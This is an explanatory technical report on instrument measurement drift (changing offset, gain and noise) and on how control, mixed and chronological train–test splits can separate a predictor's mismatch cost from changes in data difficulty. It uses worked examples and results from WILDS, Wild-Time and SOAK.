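# Testing predictors on later data when measurement noise drifts over time

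## Why measurements taken at different times differ

Measurement drift is a change over time in how an instrument responds to the same thing. A scale that showed 70.0 kg for a steel weight last spring may show 70.6 kg for the same weight this spring. This matters for machine learning because many predictors take instrument readings as input. They estimate pollution from cheap air sensors, identify a radio transmitter from its signal, or guess an intended movement from electrodes on the scalp. Such predictors often do well on data from the period when they were built and noticeably worse on data from a few months later.

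Here, a predictor is a trained model that maps a measurement to a label (such as "leak" or "no leak") or a number (such as a concentration or an angle). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs match known right answers as closely as possible. During testing, an evaluator runs the model on examples not used in training and measures its accuracy, which is the share of examples it gets right, or its typical error if the output is a number. When the instrument drifts, the result depends heavily on the dates of the examples, so evaluators compare a control test (train and test in the same period), a mixed test (train on all periods pooled) and a chronological test (train on old data, test on new).

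### One equation for a drifting instrument

A single line covers most of what can happen to a reading:

$$x = a(t)\,s + b(t) + \text{noise with spread } \sigma(t)$$

Here $s$ is the quantity of interest and $x$ is the reading. The gain $a$ is how far the reading moves when $s$ moves by one unit. The offset $b$ is what the instrument reads when $s$ is zero. The noise is random scatter that averages to zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The symbols $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ are written with a $t$ because they can change with time.

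Sensor engineers use the same straight-line model. *Not all those who drift are lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025) applies it to dissolved-oxygen probes, calls $b$ the baseline and $a$ the sensitivity, and defines sensor drift as change in those two coefficients. The model is a simplification, because many instruments produce less output than the line predicts near the top of their range, but it is enough to show what goes wrong.

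The offset can change between measurements, as it does in cheap gyroscopes, which measure rate of rotation but don't read zero when still. Hanani and Kipnis (2026), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filter for Land Navigation*, write each gyroscope reading as true rate plus bias plus noise, which is the equation above with the gain fixed at 1. The bias drifts slowly with temperature and with noise processes inside the chip, and it differs from run to run. They add that without an outside reference such as satellite positioning, the bias is hard to tell from a real slow turn of the vehicle. This difficulty is general, because a rise in $b$ can produce exactly the same $x$ as a rise in $s$.

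A sensor's gain changes when something comes between the sensor and what it measures, or when the sensing material wears out. In oxygen probes, the causes are fouling, poisoning and degradation of the membrane. In one trace that Hurst and colleagues show, the swings of the raw signal gradually shrink while the true oxygen level keeps covering the same range. Temperature also changes gain, sometimes more than age does. For the light sensors in a particle detector, *Construction, commissioning, and beam test of a pilot 3D-projection opaque water-based liquid* (2026) puts the intrinsic change over five years of storage at well below 1% and the effect of temperature at about 1.1% per degree Celsius, so a two-degree difference in room temperature would change the gain more than the five years of storage did.

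The spread of the noise can change too. Salathe, Abgrall and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic calibration of gamma-ray detectors deployed in uncontrolled environments*, took a detector from −25 °C to +50 °C while software kept re-estimating its gain. The known peaks in the spectrum stayed within 1% of their correct positions, but they widened in the cold and narrowed again as the detector warmed. Wider peaks mean that repeated measurements of the same energy scattered more, which correcting the gain could not fix. Radiation damage is another cause. According to *Conceptual Design of a Novel Highly Granular Crystal Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2026), it raises the noise of a collider's light sensors and changes their gain at the same time.

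### Jumps, slow change and change that comes back

A session is one uninterrupted recording, during which the instrument keeps its state. $a$ and $b$ tend to change gradually within a session and can jump between sessions, because the device was switched off and on again. For instance, *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025) notes that a motion sensor's bias changes while the sensor runs and again after a power cycle.

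The number of days between two datasets can be a poor guide to how much they differ, because a single restart can change the hardware as much as weeks of undisturbed drift. Superconducting qubits, the basic units of one kind of quantum computer, work at about 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, so a full restart means warming the machine to room temperature and cooling it again. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Characterization of Transmon Qubit Stability with Thermal Cycling*, followed 27 qubits through four such cycles. The qubits' maximum frequencies typically stayed within 0.5%, but their magnetic offsets changed unpredictably from cycle to cycle, as did the pattern of microscopic defects that disturbs each qubit. Li and colleagues scored how similar that pattern was on two dates. While the machine stayed cold, the score fell from above 0.8 to about 0.4 over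 hundreds of hours. Across a single restart it fell to about 0.3, a level that undisturbed drift took more than 1,000 hours to reach.

Recalibration is meant to correct drift, but it also causes sudden changes in noise. *Precise Image Generation on Current Noisy Quantum Computing Devices* (2023) describes a training run on an IBM processor during which a recalibration changed the machine's noise levels. The model recovered, but it was still training at the time. A predictor trained on drifted readings and then frozen cannot adjust to a recalibrated instrument, whose readings differ from those in its training data.

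Researchers who study changing data classify these patterns by how they unfold. In the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), an abrupt change happens at one moment, and an incremental change happens smoothly, as when a membrane slowly fouls. A gradual change is a transition during which old and new behaviour both occur and the odds of each shift, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "slow". A recurring change brings back an old state, usually with the seasons.

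One instrument can show several of these patterns. The gain of the gamma-ray detector followed the temperature down and up again, so outdoors it would cycle daily and yearly. The gain also shifted abruptly twice at nearly the same temperature, which Salathe and colleagues think came from the crystal. Jumps can also happen without a restart. In *Stability studies on subtractively-fabricated CMOS-compatible superconducting transmon qubits* (2025), a qubit showed both sudden frequency jumps and slow drift over 95 hours of continuous cooling.

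The pattern of change affects which old data are useful. If the change recurs every year, readings from last January may resemble this January's more closely than readings from October do. Sparse data can hide the pattern, because even a gradual change looks like a sudden jump if the only two recording sessions are a month apart.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians name mismatches between training data and later data according to what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the mix of readings changes, but a given reading still implies the same thing about the label. In label shift, the mix of labels changes, but a given label still produces the same distribution of readings. For example, more patients have flu in flu season, but the symptoms of flu are the same. Hinder and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. Others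 use it only for a change in what a reading implies about the label, which Hinder and colleagues call "real drift". The narrower sense is more useful for instruments.

Suppose "leak" means that $s$ is above 50, and the instrument has gain 2 and offset 10. The boundary is then at a reading of 110. If the offset drifts up to 20, the boundary moves to 120. A reading of 115 used to mean a leak and now means $s = 47.5$, no leak, even though the pipes haven't changed. A given $s$ now produces different readings, which rules out label shift, and the same reading can now imply a different label, which rules out covariate shift. This is concept drift in the narrow sense, a somewhat confusing name here because the definition of a leak hasn't changed. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses a better name, measurement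 shift, for a change in the measuring system.

The awkward part is that readings without labels may not reveal which of these has happened. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, gives a small example that makes this exact. At first $s$ averages 0 with variance 1, the gain is 1, the offset is 0 and the noise has variance 1. The best estimate of $s$ is then half the reading. Later the readings average 2, with the same spread as before. Choi works out two explanations, one in which only the world changed and one in which covariate shift holds. The same algebra allows a third, in which only the instrument changed:

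| What happened | New average of $s$ | New offset | Best estimate of $s$ at a reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the world changed (label shift) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| World and offset both changed, in just the proportion that keeps each reading's meaning (covariate shift) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the offset changed (concept drift, narrow sense) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three produce identical distributions of readings. The old predictor, which halves the reading, answers 1 and is right only in the middle case.

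If the gain falls while the noise grows by the right amount, the distribution of readings can stay the same even though each reading carries less information about $s$. Comparing old and new histograms would then not reveal the loss.

Choi's method assumes a stable instrument, and Choi lists ageing and recalibration among the things that can break this assumption. On real air-quality data, the method's prediction intervals contained the true value substantially less often than intended when the data moved from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. Changes in the sensors would explain this shortfall, but so might errors in estimating the correction.

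### What a predictor keeps from its training period

Training does not recover $s$ in some instrument-free way. It finds a rule that undoes the particular instrument that produced the training readings. In the simplest case the rule subtracts the old offset and divides by the old gain: $\hat{s} = (x - b_0)/a_0$. Feed this rule a reading from a later date, when the gain is $a_1$ and the offset $b_1$, and the error is

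$$\hat{s} - s = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a_0}\,s + \frac{b_1 - b_0}{a_0} + \frac{\text{noise}}{a_0}$$

The first term grows with $s$, so a change in gain causes the largest errors at high values. The second term shifts every estimate by the same amount. The third term is random, and its typical size depends on today's noise spread and yesterday's gain.

The old $\sigma$ gets in by a less obvious route. A predictor trained to make its squared errors small does not take a noisy reading at face value; it pulls the estimate towards the average value of $s$ in the training data. If that average was $\mu$ and the variance was $v$, the best linear rule is

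$$\hat{s} = \mu + w\left(\frac{x-b_0}{a_0} - \mu\right), \qquad w = \frac{a_0^2 v}{a_0^2 v + \sigma_0^2}$$

As noise increases, $w$ falls from near 1 to near 0, and the estimate moves from the reading toward $\mu$. If the instrument later becomes noisier, the right $w$ is smaller, but the old predictor still uses the old value and follows random scatter too closely. The rule also contains $\mu$ and $v$, which describe the world during training rather than the instrument. Label shift causes errors by making these values outdated. A neural network has no explicit parameter $b_0$, but it learns the same dependence from the same readings.

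The effect of drift on performance varies a lot. *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) reports that a fixed calibration model for cheap indoor air sensors performed 24.6 to 57.2% worse in a test of long-term drift.

Drift violates the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training, in testing and in later use, comes from the same probability distribution. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next beyond what that distribution already gives. This assumption makes a test score a fair estimate of future accuracy. If $b$ differs between March and September, so does the distribution of $x$ for the same $s$, so the readings are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because all the readings in a session share the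 offset the session began with. Ten thousand readings from one session therefore give a large sample of the noise but only one sample of the offset after a restart.

Hinder and colleagues prove that data have no drift exactly when they are statistically independent of the time of collection. So if readings contain any information about when they were taken, they are drifting. *Learning the noise fingerprint of quantum devices* (2021) describes an example in which a classifier learned to distinguish outputs collected from the same quantum processor 24 hours apart.

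Shuffling the data before splitting it hides drift in the measurement noise but doesn't remove it. If we pool two years of readings, shuffle them, and set aside a random fifth for testing, the training and test sets both follow the average distribution over the two years, so the i.i.d. assumption appears to hold. But the instrument's noise next month may differ from that average.

### What retraining can and cannot undo

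Retraining on new labelled readings works only if those readings still distinguish the values of $s$ that matter. A changed offset preserves these distinctions because it shifts every reading by the same amount, leaving their order and spacing unchanged, so a retrained predictor can learn the new offset. Eastwood and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers used with a new camera or scanner. When only the measuring system has changed, it is often enough to recover the features the old model relied on, without learning new ones. That would not help if the meaning of the category had changed, because the model would need new labels to learn the new meaning.

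Retraining can mostly correct for a changed gain, because the predictor learns to multiply by a different number. But if the gain has fallen and the noise has not, scaling the signal back up also scales up the noise. When the ratio of $a$ to $\sigma$ drops, the readings for neighbouring values of $s$ overlap more, and no predictor, however recently trained, can separate them from a single reading. After Hurst and colleagues corrected their oxygen probes for drift in both coefficients, the signal held a steady range but was still noisy. Averaging $n$ independent readings divides the noise spread by $\sqrt{n}$, which can help where $s$ stays constant for long enough, but it does not reduce the offset, which is the same in every reading.

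An offset can also behave like noise. If it keeps changing while the new training data are being collected, the retrained predictor learns roughly its average value, and the variation around that average becomes extra scatter. An offset that changes at each restart has the same effect, unless someone takes a reference reading at the start of every session.

The cases themselves can also become harder to classify. If more of the new cases lie close to the boundary between "leak" and "no leak", accuracy will fall even if the instrument is perfectly stable and the predictor was trained recently. A low score on new data may therefore have little to do with the age of the training data, and an evaluator who sees only that score cannot tell how much of the lost accuracy retraining would recover.

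## The control, mixed and chronological tests, and how to read them together

If a predictor trained on last year's readings does worse on this year's, an evaluator with labelled readings from both years can find out how much of the lost accuracy retraining would recover. The evaluator trains new copies of the predictor on different periods and tests them all on this year's readings.

### What goes into each test

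Names such as "old-to-new" give the training period first and the test period second. Held-out examples are those the evaluator sets aside before training.

| Test | Training data | Test data | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, old-to-old | Old | Held-out old | Accuracy when the predictor was new |
| Control, new-to-new | New | Held-out new | Accuracy after retraining on new data |
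| Mixed | Old and new, pooled | The same held-out new | Accuracy on new data for one predictor that has seen both periods |
| Chronological, old-to-new | Old | The same held-out new | Accuracy on new data if nobody updates the predictor |

Only the chronological test resembles ordinary use, where no labelled examples exist yet for the period the predictor will be used in. The new-to-new and mixed tests need labels from that period, so they can explain a loss only after it has happened.

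The table omits the common default, a random split of the pooled readings, because it scores old and new examples together. The mixed test may use much the same training data, but it scores only the new examples.

Other authors use these names differently. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automatic comment moderation, uses "control" for training data sampled from the whole span of its corpus, which makes it a mixed test in this report's terms. "In-distribution" can refer to any of the tests except the chronological one. Checking which examples went into training and testing is safer than relying on the name.

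### Splitting the loss in two

The loss that users notice is old-to-old accuracy minus old-to-new accuracy. Write $A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}$ for the accuracy of a predictor with old training data on new examples, and likewise for the other combinations. Adding and subtracting the new-to-new accuracy gives

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{old}\to\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{old}\to\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}}\right)}_{\text{difficulty change}} + \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{new}\to\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}\to\text{new}}\right)}_{\text{mismatch cost}}$$

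The difficulty change compares two predictors that each have up-to-date training data. If it is positive, accuracy would have fallen even with retraining. The mismatch cost compares a predictor trained on old data with one trained on new data, both tested on the same new examples, so it measures the accuracy that retraining would recover.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any predictor and any data. Either part can be negative. When the new examples are easier, the difficulty change is negative and hides some of the mismatch effect, so a predictor can look stable while its training data go out of date. A negative mismatch effect means the old training data worked better on new examples than the new training data did, perhaps because the old training set was larger.

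"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading word here, because it depends on the predictor and the amount of training data as well as on the readings. If the evaluator retrains a large neural network on fifty new examples, new-to-new accuracy will probably be poor. The new period will then look hard and the accuracy lost to mismatch will look small, even if only the instrument's offset has changed.

### Two faults with almost the same score

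Take two equally common classes, "no leak" and "leak". In the old period their readings average 0 and 2, with normally distributed noise of spread 1. The predictor is a single threshold, and it answers "leak" for any reading above it. For a threshold $c$, class averages $m_0$ and $m_1$, and noise spread $\sigma$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-m_0}{\sigma}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

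where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The best threshold for the old data is halfway between the averages, at 1. Both terms then use $\Phi(1)$, and old-to-old accuracy is 84.1%.

In example A, the instrument's offset rises by 1, so the averages move to 1 and 3. The old threshold now equals the "no leak" average, so half of the "no leak" readings are misclassified as leaks. The predictor still catches 97.7% of leaks, so its overall accuracy is 73.9%. Retraining on new data moves the threshold to 2 and restores accuracy to 84.1%. Training on equal amounts of old and new data puts the threshold at 1.5, which gives 81.2% accuracy on the new readings.

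In example B, the offset doesn't change, but the noise spread rises to 1.5. The best threshold is still 1, whether the training data are old, new or pooled, so all the tests on new readings give the same result of $\Phi(1/1.5)$, or 74.8%.

| | Old-to-old | Old-to-new | New-to-new | Mixed | Difficulty change | Mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offset rises by 1 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 0 | 10.3 points |
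| B: noise spread rises to 1.5 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 9.4 points | 0 |

(The last two columns come from unrounded accuracies.)

Chronological accuracy is 73.9% in A and 74.8% in B, and it would be 73.9% in both if B's noise spread were 1.56. It is impossible to tell from these scores alone that retraining recovers the whole loss in A and none of it in B. Splitting the errors by class would give a hint, because A's errors are nearly all false alarms, while B's are evenly divided between the classes.

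Real instruments can have both faults at once. If the offset rises by 1 and the noise spread rises to 1.5, old-to-new accuracy is 70.4% and new-to-new accuracy is 74.8%. The difficulty change is again 9.4 points, but the mismatch cost is only 4.3. The same change in offset lowers accuracy by less than half as much as it did in A, because the right threshold now also misclassifies many of the readings that a wrong threshold would. So the mismatch cost doesn't measure how far the instrument has drifted.

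The examples assume that both classes are equally common in both periods. If most of the leaks came from one period, a predictor trained on pooled data could do well just by recognising the period.

### Reading a mixed score

The predictor in example A scored 81.2% after training on labelled readings with the new offset, so the score isn't evidence that it copes with drift. Suppose the offset rises by another 1 in the following period, so that the averages become 2 and 4. The pooled predictor, with its threshold at 1.5, falls to 65.1%. The original falls to 57.9%, and one trained only on the middle period gets 73.9%. A good mixed score shows that one model can fit both periods when it is trained on both, but it doesn't measure how the model will do on a period it wasn't trained on.

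A poor mixed score is also ambiguous. Suppose the offset jumps by 2 in a single step, so that "no leak" readings now average 2, as "leak" readings did before. A predictor trained on equal shares of both periods puts its threshold at 2 and scores 73.9% on new readings. The new readings are no harder to classify, since a predictor trained on them alone still reaches 84.1%. The mixed score is lower because a reading near 2 used to suggest a leak and now suggests the opposite, so no single threshold works well for both periods.

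Adding the date as an input would fix the mixed score in this case, because the predictor could learn a separate threshold for each period, but it would still have no threshold for the next period.

### Same test examples, same amount of training data

The mismatch cost is informative because both of its scores come from the same examples. The more common method compares one predictor's accuracy on held-out old data with its accuracy on new data, which measures the whole loss, not just the part due to mismatch. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing predictors under changed conditions, illustrates the problem with photographs of wheat. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the plants grow closer together, so if the test fields were denser, accuracy would be lower there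 even with local training data.

A dataset of police stops in New York gave results much like example B. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but when Koh and colleagues trained predictors on the groups with the worst results, the differences did not shrink. They attributed the gap to noisier data for some groups, possibly caused by biased policing, and left the dataset out of their benchmark because the shift did not cause the gap.

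In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) kept the test period fixed. For each of eight language tasks, they trained predictors on one period at a time, using training sets of about equal size, and compared them on the same test set. Their measure $D$ is the mismatch cost with its sign reversed when the training data are older than the test data. Over five years, the loss ranged from about 1 point for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review to 40 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet (in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms). Some of the loss on the party task may be label shift, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020. The sizes of these losses are a poor guide to sensors, but an instrument's mismatch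 cost also includes changes in the world along with changes in the hardware.

With more than two periods, the scores form a grid, with training periods as rows and test periods as columns. Each row follows one predictor into the future, with the difficulty of the test data changing at every step, while each column compares predictors on the same test period. *Drift Happens* (2026) fills in such a grid for several neural network designs, setting aside 30% of each period for testing, and measures decay relative to a model's scores on periods it has already seen. Because this comparison runs along a row, the decay includes any change in difficulty. The columns could be used to separate that change from the rest of the decay, but each predictor trains on every period up to a given date, so the up-to-date comparison is a mixed test rather than a pure new-to-new one.

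The amount of training data should also be held fixed. It makes little difference for a single threshold. Placing the threshold midway between the class averages of just 20 readings, 10 from each class, lowers the score by about 0.6 points on average compared with the ideal position. A neural network has far more parameters to fit and can gain much more from extra data. If the old period supplied 50,000 examples and the new one 2,000, a low new-to-new score could simply be due to the smaller training set.

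There are two ways to match the training set sizes. *No Time Like the Present* randomly discards comments from the pooled set until it is as small as the chronological one, then removes from the test data any comment that is also in the pooled set. Koh and colleagues build their mixed training sets by replacing old examples with new ones instead of adding to them. If most of the data come from the old period, shrinking the larger set may produce an old-to-new score well below that of the predictor people actually use. The evaluator can report that predictor's score as well, and use the matched score to calculate how much the mismatch lowers the score.

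In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras and divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days. They trained on everything up to one interval and tested on the next. As an upper bound, they used an "oracle" trained and tested on all of that camera's intervals. The oracle has seen the relevant season, but it also has more training examples, and its test set includes intervals that the chronological test doesn't. The gap between the two results therefore can't be attributed to the mismatch between training and test conditions alone.

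The same study supports adding a predictor with no local training. Across 20 cameras, an off-the-shelf species recogniser averaged 75.8%. Straightforward retraining on each camera's past images lowered the average on the next interval to 53.2%, while a more careful recipe raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the poor result to changing scenes and to training sets in which some species hardly appear. Old-to-new accuracy can therefore be low because the training went badly, in which case a small change to the training method may help more than newer data.

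### The Same/Other/All procedure

A single pair of training and test sets gives one number, without showing how much it would vary with different examples. *SOAK* (Same/Other/All K-fold cross-validation; Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison into a form of cross-validation, the standard method of dividing data into parts and testing on each part in turn. It works for any division into subsets, such as regions, hospitals or, here, periods.

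1. Label every example with its period, and assign it at random to one of $K$ folds, so that each period is spread evenly across the folds.
2. Choose a test period and a test fold. The test set is every example that belongs to both.
3. Build three training sets, leaving out the test fold each time. "Same" contains the examples from the test period, "Other" those from every other period, and "All" contains both.
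4. Train a predictor on each set and score all three on the test set.
5. Repeat for every fold and every period. With $S$ periods this takes $3SK$ training runs, or 90 for three periods and ten folds.
6. For each test period, subtract the Same score from the Other score in each fold, and do likewise for All and Same. Then run a paired t-test on each set of $K$ differences.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

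$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of the $K$ differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation. The test compares $t$ with a t-distribution that has $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Pairing helps because a fold with unusually hard examples lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

When the test period is the newest, Same is the new-to-new control, All is the mixed test, and Other is the chronological test. When the test period is the old one, Same is the old-to-old control. With two periods, one run of the procedure therefore gives every term of the loss identity. The predictor never receives the period label as an input, so it can't learn a separate threshold for each period directly from that label.

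For any earlier test period, Other is no longer chronological. If the data cover 2023, 2024 and 2025 and the test period is 2024, Other contains 2023 and 2025. Training on data from both sides of the test period can make a steady drift look harmless. In example A, training offsets of 0 and 2 would give exactly the right threshold for a test offset of 1. To keep the test chronological, the evaluator has to restrict Other to periods before the test period.

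The random folds also need to keep each session whole, because readings from one session share an offset. If a session is split between folds, Same and All train on readings with the same offset as the test readings, while Other doesn't. Some of the apparent effect of mismatch would then come from the shared offset. The software for the procedure has a grouping option that keeps related examples in the same fold, and for instruments the natural group is the session.

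The software does not match training sizes by default. The tutorial *Newer resamplers* uses three simulated subsets of 300, 600 and 1,200 examples. For a test on the smallest subset with three folds, Same has 200 training examples, Other has 1,200 and All has 1,400. All tends to have lower error than Same, even though the three subsets come from the same distribution. According to R Documentation's *ResamplingSameOtherSizesCV*, setting the `sizes` option to 0 adds runs in which the larger training sets shrink to the size of the Same or Other set. These are the runs to use for measuring how much mismatch raises error.

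Training set size affected the results on real data as well. Hocking and colleagues applied the procedure to 20 datasets with a linear classifier and ten folds. On STL10, a set of photographs that its creators had divided into parts of 8,000 and 5,000, Other did better on one part and Same on the second, depending on which training set was larger. For sonar images of four river beds, Other had about three times as much training data as Same and still made more errors on every river, by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points. Adding the other rivers to the training set didn't help on any river. Data from different places or times usually showed differences like this. One exception was a survey of children's health from 2019 and 2020, where pooling the two years changed the error in predicting an autism diagnosis by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

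Any two of the ten training sets overlap heavily, so the ten differences aren't independent, and the t-test can make the result look more certain than it is. A high p-value for Other against Same doesn't prove that old data are as good as new, since the test may be too weak to detect a difference. All the folds also come from the same periods. If the new period has only one session, every fold shares that session's offset, so even a very small p-value applies only to this pair of periods and not to the next restart.

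### How WILDS and Wild-Time made the comparison

*WILDS* named the reference comparisons, and later work still uses its names. Test-to-test means training and testing under the new conditions, which is the new-to-new control. Mixed-to-test is the mixed test, and train-to-train is the old-to-old control. Koh and colleagues prefer test-to-test and mixed-to-test, which both score models on the new conditions. They never ran test-to-test, because none of their datasets had enough new data to match the size of the original training set, so they used mixed-to-test where they could. They call it a sanity check that one model can fit both conditions, and note that it may understate how well a model trained only on the new conditions would do.

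Their cell-image dataset, RxRx1, shows how much the choice of reference matters. A predictor identifies from a microscope image which of more than 1,100 gene-silencing treatments the cells received. The images come from 51 experiments, and small differences in laboratory conditions make each experiment's images look different. These batch effects resemble the jumps between an instrument's sessions, although the data are split by experiment, not date.

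Koh and colleagues trained a predictor on images from 33 experiments. Its accuracy was 35.9% on other images from the same experiments and 29.9% on images from 14 new ones, an apparent loss of 6.0 points. For the mixed test, they replaced 14 of the training experiments with images from the new experiments, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the new experiments rose to 39.8%, 9.9 points higher than before. If the mixed score stands in for new-to-new, the difficulty change is 35.9 − 39.8, or −3.9 points, and the usual comparison understated the effect of the mismatch by more than a third. The new test images were easier mainly because they contained slightly more of a cell type on which the predictor did well and less of one on which it did badly.

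The 9.9 points may be somewhat too high. Each well was photographed at two sites, and the mixed training set used one site from each new experiment while the test set used the other. The predictor could therefore train on a neighbouring view of the same cells, with the same treatment, before the test. Training on some wells and testing on others would show how much this helped.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to data ordered by date. Its standard split uses data from before a cut-off date for training and data from after it for testing. Its mixed split keeps the same test period but draws the training data from all dates. The table shows results for ordinary training on both splits and on the old-to-old control. Scores are percentages correct, except for mortality, where they are AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a patient who died above one who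 survived.

| Task | Old-to-old | Chronological (standard split) | Mixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from US yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject category of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

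For five of the six tasks, the mixed score recovers most of the drop from the old-to-old score, which suggests that the later examples are not much harder and that most of the loss comes from mismatch between the two periods. Yao and colleagues draw that conclusion for all six, but readmission doesn't fit, because adding later data to the training set lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Later admissions may be harder to predict, or one model may not fit both periods well. The drop could also be chance, because the chronological score for that task had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across repeated training runs.

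The yearbook row in the original comparison needs a small correction. It gives 82.0% for the standard split, which matches the main result for fine-tuning, a method that updates the model as each year's data arrive. Ordinary training scored 79.5%, so the gap to the mixed split is about 15 points, not 13. The description of the mixed split also doesn't mention matching training sizes, so some of the gains could come from having more data.

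### Measures that separate failure to adapt from harder data

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), start from the same complaint: a falling score may mean that the model hasn't kept up or that the later data are harder to learn. Where the loss identity subtracts, their main measure divides. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained on period $t$, the Temporal Transfer Ratio is

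$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

This is old-to-new accuracy divided by new-to-new accuracy, capped at 1. It clearly separates the two worked examples, giving 88% for A and 100% for B. The Temporal Adaptation Score does the same for several later periods, dividing average old-to-new accuracy by average new-to-new accuracy.

Iovine and colleagues applied this control to the yearbook portraits. One model for the period around 1970 scored about 99% on that period and 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score was about 90%. They conclude that the drop came largely from harder data. Dividing 77 by 0.9 gives an accuracy near 86% for a model trained and tested on the later periods. Of the 22 points lost, then, roughly 13 came from harder data and 9 from the mismatch between training and test periods. They are right that harder data caused most of the drop, but retraining would still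 have recovered a substantial amount.

*Wild-Time* seems to suggest the opposite for the same portraits, with a mixed score of 94.6% after a 1970 cut-off. Both results can be true. The *Wild-Time* score is an average over several decades, and even its mixed predictor dropped to 78.6% in the worst year, so some years may be hard while most are not. The reference models also differ in how much data they learn from. A model trained on pooled decades of portraits has more examples than one trained on a single year, so some of the apparent difficulty in the yearly comparison may be due to a shortage of data.

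A ratio also goes up when the retrained model gets worse, which is easier to see from a difference in accuracy. On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues report an adaptation score of 80.1% for Synaptic Intelligence, a method that limits changes to what a model learned earlier, and 75.9% for plain fine-tuning. But fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on later images, at 27.1% against 26.8%, so someone choosing on the ratio alone would pick the less accurate method. Capping the ratio at 1 also loses information, because it hides cases where old training data beat new.

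They add two measures of how long a model lasts. The Stability Horizon is the largest number of steps ahead at which the transfer ratio still meets a chosen minimum. Because the formula takes the largest such step, a model that fails for two seasons and recovers in the third gets credit for all three, which matters for instruments whose drift follows the seasons. The Drift Horizon adds up changes in accuracy until they pass a limit:

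$$S_h = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t,t+h) - A(t,t)| - \epsilon\bigr)$$

The sum starts at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for random variation. The reference is $A(t,t)$, the old-to-old score, so this measure doesn't separate mismatch from difficulty. With $\epsilon$ near zero and the limit of 0.15 that Iovine and colleagues used for satellite images, a predictor facing either example A or example B in every later period would exceed the limit at the second step. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a large improvement in accuracy would also exceed the limit.

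## Checking whether the order of collection gives away the answer

The control, mixed and chronological tests all need examples of every class in every period. An evaluator can check for this before splitting the data by plotting each example's label against its collection time. If each class was collected in a separate period, a predictor can get the label right just by using drift to identify when the instrument took the reading. Drift then raises accuracy instead of lowering it as it did in examples A and B.

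The class and the collection time are confounded, meaning that they vary together and either could explain the result. This happens easily because changing the class is often the slowest step of an experiment. For example, flushing a gas line takes longer than making another recording, so it is natural to finish one gas before starting the next.

For a large dataset, a table of sessions against classes is easier to read than a plot. The table can also be used to calculate the share of labels one would get right by always guessing the session's most common class, without using any readings. With two equally common classes, that share is near 50% if the classes are well mixed (somewhat higher if sessions are short) and 100% if the session determines the label. Time since the start of the session needs a separate plot, because an instrument may drift in the same way each time it warms up.

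### An 84% score from readings that contain no signal

In example C, the class has no effect on the readings, which are just the offset plus noise of spread 1. The laboratory records class 0 while the offset is 0, and class 1 later, when the offset is 2. On a random pooled split, the best threshold is 1 and accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. This is the same as the old-to-old accuracy in example A, where the readings did depend on whether there was a leak.

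If the laboratory had interleaved the classes, measuring half of each class at each offset, both classes would have had the same distribution of readings, and no threshold could have been more than 50% accurate.

| Test | One class per period | Classes interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Random pooled split | 84.1% | 50% |
| Control, old-to-old | 100% | 50% |
| Control, new-to-new | 100% | 50% |
| Mixed | 84.1% | 50% |
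| Chronological, old-to-new | 0% | 50% |

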